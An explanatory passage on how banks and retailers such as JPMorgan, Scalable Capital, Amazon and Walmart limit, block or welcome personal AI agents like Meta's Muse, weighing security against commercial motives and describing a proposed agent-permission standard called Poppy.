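A bank can limit an agent's powers without blocking it entirely. JPMorgan lets customers share data through connections like the one from the financial technology company Plaid, which Muse uses to read balances and transactions. In August the German bank Scalable Capital went further and let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

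Banks also protect their profits by refusing agents. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* notes that American savings accounts paid an average of 0.38% in June 2025, while the best online accounts paid over 4%. On $10,000, that is $38 a year instead of more than $400. Most customers never get round to moving their money, but an agent could move it for them every month and return it in time to pay the bills.

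Banks may also want to charge for access. In July 2025 a JPMorgan employee complained in a memo that data requests from companies such as Plaid were "massively taxing our systems", according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). Plaid later agreed to pay the bank for the data. According to Beliūnas, the big banks have built their own agents and are negotiating to sell outside agents access. The security risk is still real, but a bank that cared only about security would have little reason to prefer its own agent over an equally safe outside one.

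### Amazon and Walmart

Amazon barred Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site in September, calling it a safety risk (Fielding, 2026, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). According to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026), Amazon had first asked Meta to keep the agent off the site, and Meta had refused. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

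A shop has some reason to be careful about agents, since it handles the returns and complaints when one orders the wrong thing. But Amazon also sells advertising in its search results and has its own shopping assistant. A customer who sends Muse to buy batteries sees none of the advertisements, and Muse could just as easily buy the batteries elsewhere.

*뱅크오브아메리카, AI 에이전트에 로그인 정보 넘기지 말라 경고…JP모건은 이미 차단* (송, 2026) reports that Walmart has opened its shop to agents. Walmart competes with Amazon, so it has a commercial reason to welcome customers Amazon turns away. Its decision still suggests that a large retailer can consider the risk manageable.

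Meta is responding to the refusals by developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, which makes AI for customer service. Hong reports that it would cover how a personal agent identifies itself to a business and gets the customer's permission. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that block agents are helping to design it. If it works, a bank could recognise Ruth's agent without her password and let it pay the restaurant but not empty her savings account. The standard would also make agents much easier to block, because shops would no longer have to guess which customers were software.
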